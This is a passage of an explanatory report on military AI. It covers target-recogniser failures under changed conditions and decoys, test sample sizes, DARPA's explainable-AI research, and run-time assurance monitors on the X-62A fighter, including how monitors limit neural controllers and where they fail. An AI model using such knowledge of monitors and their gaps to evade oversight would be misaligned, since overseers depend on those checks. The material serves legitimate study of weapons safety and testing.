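An enemy changes the conditions on purpose, through camouflage, decoys or false sensor data. An enemy who finds a recogniser's weak spot can exploit it every time, whereas bad weather exposes one only as often as that weather occurs. The average score over many test conditions then poorly predicts performance in the field, and the score in the worst condition the enemy can create matters more. Software that flags unfamiliar images offers limited protection, because a good decoy looks familiar.

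### When targets become rare

Conditions can also change without any vehicle looking different. Suppose a recogniser flags 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. A force uses it on 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them tanks. A week later, most of the tanks have left.

| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
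| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The model and its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both weeks, but almost all the alerts now come from the much larger group of harmless vehicles. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced a similar imbalance.

The calculation is short enough to do before a mission. An alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a tank by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. With 50 tanks, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 18 to 19. With 10, they start at 1 to 99 and reach only 18 to 99. But the commander needs an estimate of how many tanks are present, and may be using the recogniser to get that estimate.

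A detection rate alone is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust an alert. The published figure of 60 per cent for Maven does not show how many of its alerts were right, because it came without a false-alarm rate or the proportion of tanks among the objects. The screen may not show that the share of correct alerts has fallen. A crew that found half its alerts correct in the first week could trust them just as much in the second, when six in seven are false.

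To make nine alerts in ten correct with only 10 tanks present, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without losing any detections. A person checking the alerts could achieve the same result if they have time and see evidence the recogniser did not use.

### Operational design domains and validity envelopes

The recogniser and its alarms may miss some changes, so developers need to state the system's limits beforehand. An operational design domain is the written set of conditions for which a system is designed and approved. The term comes from self-driving cars, whose developers specify roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Aircraft flight manuals have long set similar limits, such as those on speed, altitude and flight in icing conditions. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) applies the idea to cameras used to detect drones, and notes that collecting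 and labelling real images across the whole domain is costly, especially in bad weather.

The validity envelope is the set of conditions in which test evidence supports claims about performance. It can be much smaller than the design domain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers trained it on data from many climates but validated it only in temperate Europe. The weapon may perform badly in the tropics, and repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score at the European test site can make its tropical performance worse.

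For an invented drone that looks for tanks, part of the document might read as follows.

| Condition | Design domain | Tested so far | Check in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle below the horizon | 30° to 60° | 30° and 45° | Software computes it from the drone's position and camera |
| Ground | Farmland, desert, snow | Farmland and desert | Commander checks before launch; camera check is unreliable |
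| Visibility | Over 3 km | Over 5 km | Weather report and onboard sensors |
| Vehicles | Twelve types of tank, mixed with civilian traffic | Nine types, all undamaged | No dependable automatic check |

To write such a table, developers and military users have to agree on which conditions matter. They need measurable limits, such as "visibility over 3 km", because a programmer cannot use "good weather". Testers then report detections and false alarms for each combination of conditions. If a combination has no results, the force can test it, remove it from the approved domain, or knowingly accept the risk. After retraining, every result in the table needs checking again, because the new version may fail on images that the old one got right.

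The conditions in the first row of the table are easy to monitor because the drone already records position, altitude, time and camera angle, and ordinary code can compare them with limits. The last row is hard to monitor because recognising snow or an untested type of vehicle requires another learned model, with the weaknesses that Li and colleagues describe. The commander therefore has to do some of the checking before launch, by comparing the table with weather reports and intelligence about the area.

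Enforcing a limit means acting when a check fails. The code might block an attack, switch the drone to observation, or ask an operator to decide. Run-time assurance, which uses separate safety functions, works on a similar principle. If jamming has cut the radio link, no operator can answer, so the designers must decide beforehand whether the drone breaks off or continues. Breaking off is safer for civilians but lets the enemy stop an attack by creating conditions outside the limits. A force must also decide who may waive a limit, and must record each waiver, or crews under pressure will waive limits informally.

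In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argued that restricting AI to narrow uses also lets operators keep a fairly good intuition of what its results should look like. They can then question an answer that seems wrong. That advantage shrinks when the machine examines more images than any person could review.

### How much testing is enough

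A recogniser that has never failed in tests may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n*. If there is one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000.

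Testers would thus need to try about 3,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate in the tank example was no higher than 0.1 per cent. That bound would apply only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Three camera angles, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly across them, each combination gets 50, and no false alarms in 50 trials supports an upper bound of only about 6 per cent for that combination. Showing a rate of 0.1 per cent or lower for each combination would take 180,000 trials.

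The trials must also be independent. Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Three thousand video frames of one parked tank may therefore provide little more evidence than a few separate sightings.

Simulation can supply large numbers of images cheaply. For *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia, Bastian and their co-authors created six sets of simulated aerial images, one for each weather condition, and trained a detector on each. Such images can help find weaknesses, but a low failure rate in simulated snow does not establish a low failure rate in real snow. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights, since real-world testing was essential for finding hidden faults in self-driving cars. She recommends that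 governments build physical test ranges for AI.

Trials on even a good range are representative only in some respects. Testers can reproduce a sensor, a viewing angle, a distance and real snow, but they may not have the enemy's newest vehicles. Defense One observes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Testers also cannot randomly sample an enemy's future choices. The 3/*n* bound is reasonable for the physical conditions they have covered, but it does not apply to a disguise that nobody has tried, however many trials they run.

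Combat provides more realistic data, but it arrives late and is hard to label. The images of Russian tanks near Kyiv did not exist until the invasion began. After a strike, someone has to confirm that the wreck was a tank before testers can count the alert as correct, and a tank that the recogniser missed may leave no record. The results also become less relevant as the enemy changes vehicles and tactics, so a force needs to date its test evidence and decide when it is too old to use.

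Target recognisers may have a simpler task at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports an argument that they could be good enough for a declared war zone at sea even if they could not identify particular ships, because civilian vessels would have had time to leave and almost anything still there would be hostile. This lower standard depends on the assumption that civilians have left, and trials on warships cannot show whether a fishing boat has stayed behind.

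## DARPA's explainable AI programme and what explanations do for operators

Test results show how a recogniser performed on past images. An operator who sees a new alert may also want to know why the software raised it, in case the reason is bad. An explanation is information produced by or about a model to show what influenced an output, though it may not be faithful to the model. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme to find out whether explanations help people use learned models.

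### What the programme tested

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes DARPA's aim of building systems that could explain their rationale to a user, show their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Conveying future behaviour is the kind of predictability that matters to a commander.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built the models and their displays. Some modified deep networks so that they learned features a person could name. Others built interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, and still others inferred a simpler approximation of a finished model from its inputs and outputs alone. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

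DARPA set two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst decides which of the items a model flags in a large collection of images and video deserve attention. In the other, an operator directs autonomous vehicles and decides which tasks to give them. The teams' first test tasks were mostly less military: answering questions about photographs, detecting pedestrians, recognising steps in cooking videos, playing the strategy game StarCraft II and flying a simulated drone.

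The evaluators asked each team to compare people who used the system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none. A fourth group used a standard model that offered no explanations, to show whether making a system explainable had reduced its accuracy. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction and task performance. They were also to measure whether users could predict the system's decisions in new situations and knew when not to trust it, which even a user who is very satisfied with an explanation may be unable to do.

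Turek's July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that the programme's studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through an experiment alone, many of them online, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings and cites an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the programme ended.

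His more reliable figures come from a technique that needs no operator. It compares the parts of an image that led to a decision with the evidence the model relied on in training, and corrects the decision if the two do not match. On a collection of aircraft photographs, this raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

One DARPA project studied a choice similar to one an operator might face. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, describe a simulation in which users chose which of two AI-controlled drones should deliver supplies to units in the mountains on each mission. The system described what each drone did, gave reasons based on the drone's known competences and marked the risks on a map. In one study, users saw these explanations after choosing, so that they could learn to choose better next time, but the effect was small. The researchers concluded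 that explanations would probably help more if users saw them before the decision and could apply them directly to the current mission.

### Four explanations of one image

Suppose a drone's camera shows a vehicle at the edge of a wood, and the recogniser gives it a high score for "tank". Software could explain the score in several ways.

A heat map colours the pixels that influenced the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the main methods. The simplest calculates, for each pixel, how much the tank score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *S* is the score and *x* the image. A greyscale frame of 200 by 200 pixels yields 40,000 such numbers, and the software lays them over the picture with the largest in the brightest colours.

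Gradients can miss pixels that matter. For example, a score might add a value for the gun barrel to a value for the tracks but be capped at 1. If both values are 1, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank in both places. A method called integrated gradients starts from a blank image, raises both values from 0 to 1 together and adds up the gradients along the way. The score rises until both values reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the barrel and the tracks each get a credit of 0.5. Another method, GradCAM, takes gradients at a late layer of the network, where each number summarises a patch of the picture, and produces a coarse blob.

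An operator can see in a second or two whether the bright area of a heat map lies on the vehicle or on the trees. A bright area on the trees is a good reason to doubt the alert, but one on the vehicle is much weaker evidence that the alert is correct, because the map shows which pixels influenced the network but not how the network used them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a photograph of a dog produced almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

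The software can instead show the training images that most resemble the new one, along with their labels. Like the distance detectors described earlier, it measures resemblance by comparing the network's internal lists of numbers. A DARPA team at Rutgers University instead picked the examples that should best teach a person how the model decides. People compare pictures quickly, so an operator might notice at once that all the "similar tanks" are large trucks, or that they all stand in a desert. But the search always returns images, even when none is a good match. If the network has confused a construction crane with a tank, the nearest images may well be tanks, which will seem to confirm that the crane is one.

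Turek reports that Rutgers and GE Healthcare tried the Rutgers method with radiologists, using a model that detects collapsed lungs. When shown the method's examples, the radiologists predicted the model's answer better than they diagnosed the condition. This is direct evidence that an explanation can make a model more predictable to its user, though these users were experts studying still images.

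A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would alter the answer. The software removes or replaces part of the image and runs the recogniser again until it finds a small change that turns "tank" into "truck". The operator might read that without the long dark shape at the front, the answer would be "truck". This is probably the most useful explanation for someone in a hurry, because it gives them one thing to check, such as whether the shape is a gun barrel or a fallen trunk. However, many changes may flip the answer, and the smallest is often a scatter of altered pixels that means nothing to a person, so designers have to restrict the search to changes that could really occur.

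Concept-based explanations use words. Engineers collect images with and without a gun barrel and look for a pattern of activity inside the network that distinguishes them. They do the same for tracks, turrets and wheels. When a new frame arrives, the software reports which patterns are present. Gunning and Aha describe a system from Raytheon BBN that could label an object a bicycle and give its two wheels and handlebars as the reason. A team at Charles River Analytics added or removed such concepts to measure their effect on the output.

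An operator can read an explanation such as "tracks, turret, barrel" in a second and compare it with the picture. If no barrel is visible, something is wrong. But the explanation can use only the concepts that engineers included in its vocabulary. If they left out ground colour, a network that relies partly on it will still produce a plausible list of vehicle parts.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

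All of this assumes that the explanation reflects what the model computed. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps in two ways. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

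Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed, as did a hybrid of it with GradCAM, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a basic program that outlines the shapes in a picture and involves no training. An operator given such a map would see a crisp outline of the vehicle whether or not the recogniser had learned anything about tanks.

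After the network was scrambled, the signs of the integrated gradients values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were unrelated to the original ones. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still easy to make out, so people judging the map by eye could have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. The paper used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object in these images and passed a modified version of the test. The paper still agrees that nobody should use a heat map that is independent of the model. The result suggests that a picture of a single object is a poor test, because the object's outline and the influential pixels largely coincide. A force buying such software could put a tank and a bus in the same frame and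 see which one the map highlights.

### How explanations change decisions

A faithful explanation may still lead people to worse decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of the earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI was more accurate than both the people alone and the combined team. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have looked like a success. For their own study, they chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

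Their experiments had 1,626 participants, who either classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer reached 88, a difference that could easily be chance.

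Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, a change the averages hid. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. If an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a loss of about five points when it is wrong, so the average can stay the same while people accept noticeably more wrong answers.

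That trade is worse for a recogniser when tanks are rare. In the earlier example with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the recogniser raised 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. If an explanation led an operator to approve an extra tenth of each kind of alert, it would add about one tank and five harmless vehicles to the list of targets.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the argument for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than automatically generated ones.

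These results seem to contradict Turek's statement that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The book reviews suggest how both could be true. In that task, explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong, and people working alone got most of those cases right. The researchers suggest that participants saw obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less. An operator looking at a clear daylight picture of a bus may likewise benefit from a map that highlights its roof rack. Operators depend most on the machine when the image is unclear, as with a blurred radar return, but they then have little to compare the explanation with and may gain least from it.

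Recent civilian research has not established what explanations do for users. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a trial with people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust at 7.3 for the AI without explanations, 8.8 for the AI with explanations and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The researchers took these ratings, together with the users' comments, as a strong sign of misplaced trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it is unclear how many systems claimed to be explainable to humans have been tested with people.

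The choice of measure accounts for some of the confusion. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heat maps on whether they gave enough information and whether they made the student trust the classification. A high trust rating is desirable only if the classification was right. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns operators watching for cyberattacks on drones, uses a better measure. The researchers recorded each operator's decision before and after the operator used the display, so they could distinguish people who switched to correct advice from people who abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one.

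*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds a useful control in a study with 1,150 participants. One group learned about a classifier using heat maps, another had no maps, and a third saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but were unrelated to the classifier. If the third group does as well as the first, the first group cannot have benefited from the content of the explanation.

### Studies with soldiers and targets

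Few published studies test explanations on people doing military target recognition. The most relevant recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, concerns approving strikes and used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants tended to distrust the algorithm, particularly when a strike risked high collateral damage, whereas many observers fear that soldiers will approve whatever the machine suggests. Explanations reduced participants' distrust and, in the researchers' view, made them evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

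As in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the explanations made people more willing to accept the machine's advice. That is an improvement if the soldiers had been rejecting sound recommendations, but it could put people at risk if the recommendations were bad. The abstract gives no figure for how well participants told good recommendations from bad ones, with or without explanations.

Other military experiments have tested simpler displays. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) used virtual reality to simulate a soldier's headset that marks possible threats and shows how uncertain each assessment is. Participants relied on the markings more when targets were far away and hard to see. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people identified targets from a simulated drone while an AI turned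 the aiming mark red for a target or blue for a non-target. In one condition the AI was 90 per cent accurate but its answer came 0.9 to 1.6 seconds late. On that timescale, a display can usefully add little more than a colour.

*From transparency to trust* (2026) describes a doctoral project on explaining defence detectors that combine infrared and ordinary cameras. The project includes an experiment on whether explanations lead to well-founded trust or to overreliance when the detector's reliability changes. A force would want to see such an experiment before showing heat maps to its operators.

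### Wood's argument and the replies to it

Wood thinks explanations help engineers more than commanders, and first considers weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Nobody would read an explanation produced in flight. An explanation produced before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might meet, so it would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate.

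If a person supervises the weapon, they have little time. A short explanation may omit the factor that causes an error, while a full one may take a computer scientist's training to understand. Wood also worries that commanders might assume anyone can operate an explainable system, or that training on one such system is enough for another, and that officials might treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

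Wood would rather have handlers who know one system well, and compares them to the handlers of military dogs. Nobody can read a dog's reasons, but its handler knows when it will behave. An animal psychologist with general knowledge of dogs would predict that particular dog less well. Wood's other example is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed.

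The experiments largely support him on engagements that last seconds. The dog comparison is less convincing, because a dog's character does not change overnight, whereas a software update can give a crew a recogniser that looks the same but has new faults. A handler also learns when to worry from situations experienced with the dog, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

Explanations can also be useful before a mission, without anyone having to predict every frame. Suppose testers examine the errors of the earlier snow-blind recogniser and find that the heat maps light up on white ground. They can alter the ground in the images to confirm that it causes the errors, then warn crews to distrust the recogniser on salt flats as well as in snow. Much of Wood's point stands, since the tester reads the explanation and the operator needs only the warning, but the explanation still helps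 the operator predict the weapon.

Legal reviewers can use explanations in a similar way. If a concept-based analysis indicates that the tank score depends heavily on tracks, a reviewer should ask for tests on excavators and bulldozers before approving the weapon for use near building sites. In his briefing, Turek lists several such stages where explanations could be used, including acceptance testing, regulatory review and after-action review, and says they can help show that a system's pattern of decisions is defensible. But an attractive, unfaithful heat map could become Wood's ticked box and reassure a reviewer about a weapon that needed more testing, so the explanation method has to pass its own tests first.

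The case for explanations is strongest after an incident, when investigators have time to study them. If a drone has struck a bus, they can rerun the model on the recorded frame, removing parts of the image one by one. If the output changes when the roof rack is removed, they can test other images of buses with roof racks to learn whether the error was a one-off or a fault that testing should have found. This evidence can also show whether testers, reviewers or the crew could have foreseen the error, which bears on who is to blame.

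Such an analysis covers only the machine's part. To judge the operator, investigators also need a record of what the screen showed, including any explanation, and for how long. A convincing heat map over the bus would help excuse the operator's approval, but it would also count against the decision to install that display.

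## Neural networks flying the X-62A fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, put learned models in control of a fighter in dogfights, where two aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other and each tries to get behind the other. A pilot in a dogfight has no time to read an explanation of the software's decisions. DARPA wanted pilots to trust the software enough to leave the close manoeuvring to it while they managed the wider battle. The pilots could not interpret the models, so the test team relied on hard limits and a human on standby to keep the flights safe.

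### From simulated to real dogfights

DARPA began with simulated dogfights. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies entered software pilots in knockout tournaments. In August 2020 the winning program fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and, according to The Washington Times (2024), won all five matches. Its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so the score is weak evidence of whether a person could safely fly near it.

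Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which needs no labelled images. A neural network receives data such as the speeds and positions of both aircraft and outputs control commands. The engineers write a formula that might reward getting behind the opponent and penalise crashing. Over thousands to millions of simulated steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward. The engineers do not choose the tactics the network learns, and a pilot may not recognise them.

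*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist's design in which software selected among several learned controllers, each specialised for one aspect of a fight. With a display showing which controller was active, a pilot would know roughly what kind of manoeuvre to expect, but would still have to foresee when the software would switch controllers. Airline crews have the same difficulty with autopilot modes.

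In December 2022 four developers loaded their controllers onto the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the opponents and weapons on these flights existed only in software. The programme manager said the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results. DARPA had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft.

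In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights by then and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across them, an average of about 5,000 lines per flight. The total does not show how much the controllers' behaviour changed, because retraining a network can alter every manoeuvre without any change to the code, and a long code change may affect only data recording.

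Two pilots sat in the X-62A, watched its systems and switched between the developers' controllers. They could disconnect the software at any time. Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take over, while Kohler says only that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. As the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip, things still seem to go wrong for a moment and then slowly improve. Neither Kohler nor DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports how many trips occurred. Trips could have intervened before the switch was needed, so the unused switch is weak evidence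 that the networks stayed within the limits by themselves.

The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely", but he may have meant other DARPA tests. The Defense Department said that the team had tested whether the controllers obeyed combat training rules, kept to weapons engagement zones and had a clear line of fire, but DefenseScoop's report includes no compliance rates.

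A win rate would not have shown whether a pilot could predict the controller. DARPA came closer to testing this in separate flights, for which researchers fitted two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. They wanted to know whether a pilot trusted the software to fight while the pilot did other work. But a calm pilot may be overconfident. A better test would be to ask pilots to predict the software's next manoeuvre and count how often they were right.

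### Interpretable models and opaque ones

A force could instead insist on interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects many developers' assumption that these are less accurate, at least for data made up of features that mean something to a person. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that needs more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate.

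Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She criticises DARPA for illustrating its call for explainable AI research with a graph of accuracy against explainability that was not based on any data.

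*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The paper predicts that opaque models would rarely meet that standard.

Rudin's case is strongest for the kind of data that some weapons software handles. A Patriot radar track is in effect a table row with columns for speed, altitude, angle of descent and IFF reply. A short list of learned rules might classify such tracks as well as a neural network does and be as readable as Patriot's hand-written rules. Buyers should at least require suppliers to try developing such a list.

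Rudin's argument is weaker for images because one pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so a rule has no obvious variable to use. She accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She maintains that developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy, and mentions models that reason from past cases. In such a model, the resemblance to a stored picture determines the label rather than explaining it afterwards. But a neural network may still compute the resemblance, in which case nobody can fully tell why the two pictures matched.

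Dogfighting is difficult for a different reason. The inputs can be an ordinary table of speeds, angles and distances, but the controller issues a stream of commands, and whether each command is good depends on later commands and on what the opponent does. A pilot might understand every rule in a readable controller and still not foresee where the aircraft would be in ten seconds. Rudin's main examples are single predictions about a person or a cable, so they do not show whether a readable controller could fly as well as a neural network.

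Speed makes readable rules less useful, just as it does explanations. Kendall said that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and that a person who tries to intervene will lose.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance leaves the opaque controller in place and limits what it can do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A monitor receives the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, together with the main controller's proposed command. If the command would cause the aircraft to breach a limit, a backup controller changes or replaces it. Once the aircraft is safe, the main controller's commands pass through again. The limits might be a minimum altitude, a minimum distance from other aircraft or the edge of a permitted area.

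Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the network. They do not have to repeat this work when the network changes, which matters because the programme rewrites its software between flights. Relying on testing alone is hardly practical. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, cite an estimate that proving an autonomous controller safe by traditional methods might take hundreds of billions of hours.

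Ordinary F-16s already carry such a system to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The X-62A's safety trips work on the same principle, except that they hand control to a person instead of returning it to the network. An aircraft with nobody aboard also needs to return control to the network automatically.

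### An altitude floor

Suppose that a network is flying at 800 feet per second and must stay above 18,700 feet. The backup controller levels the wings and pulls up at 4 g, of which 1 g holds the aircraft up and about 3 g bends its path. It takes one second to start. If *V* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), the height lost before the aircraft levels out is roughly

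*V* sin *γ* × 1 second + *V*² (1 − cos *γ*) / 3*g*.

| Dive angle | Lost in the first second | Lost in the pull-up | Backup must start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 274 ft | 400 ft | about 19,370 ft |
| 40° | 514 ft | 1,550 ft | about 20,760 ft |

The monitor repeats this calculation many times a second. In a 20-degree dive at 20,000 feet, it lets the network's command through. In a 40-degree dive at the same altitude, it would already be too late, so the monitor must use the predicted path rather than the current altitude. After the pull-up, it returns control as soon as the network's next command is safe. If the network keeps commanding a dive, control may pass back and forth between the two, so some designs keep the backup in charge until the aircraft meets a set condition.

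Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a smoother method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, calculates the margin, which is how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup manoeuvre began now. It then sends the aircraft (1 − *λ*) times the pilot's command plus *λ* times the backup's. The weight *λ* is 1 at the limit and shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If engineers set *λ* to a half at a margin of 100 feet, it is an eighth at 300 feet, where the pilot has nearly full control.

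The team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and a test pilot tried to fly through both. The aircraft stayed between them, though it bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit. The pilot regained control after turning away. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 test scenarios, some of which combined altitude limits with a boundary on the map. The measured g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds, and any mathematical guarantee of this kind holds only as far as the model matches the aircraft.

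Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software, and these flights tested it with a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had used a neural network instead of a human pilot, but in a simulation of the X-62A. In principle, it should not matter whether a human or a neural network is flying, since the guarantee covers any command.

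A pilot flying nearby could then rely on the aircraft staying above 18,700 feet, and so fly safely underneath, even without being able to predict anything else about it. An enemy who discovered this floor could escape by diving below it.

### Why a monitor cannot recognise a lawful target

A monitor can also block a weapon's launch outside a permitted area, after a set time, or within a given distance of a hospital whose coordinates it has stored. Instruments measure position and time well unless an enemy jams or falsifies the navigation signal. The backup action is even simpler than pulling up an aircraft, since the weapon can just hold fire.

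But no instrument measures whether an object is a lawful target. If engineers add the rule "launch only at tanks", the monitor has to rely on a recogniser to label the object. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank, the monitor allows a launch at the bus, even if the monitor's own code has no errors.

A second recogniser helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each mislabels 5 per cent of buses independently, both will mislabel the same bus one time in 400. If they learned from the same images, they may fail on the same buses, and the rate of shared errors could stay near 5 per cent. The two Patriot batteries similarly made the same mistake. Even a correct label may not be enough to justify an attack, because a tank's crew may be surrendering.

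*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not yet flown with real-world sensors or against uncooperative opponents, so the 2023 dogfights tested neither. The Air Force added a sensor in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI controller using an infrared sensor made 27 intercepts of a live target in eight flights. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a T-38, a US training jet. The controller had to reach the right position relative to the T-38, but an intercept does not require it to judge whether an aircraft is hostile.

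In the same month, according to Tinker Air Force Base, another X-62A project tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The two projects make the aircraft better at finding things and staying within boundaries, and leave legal judgement to people.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

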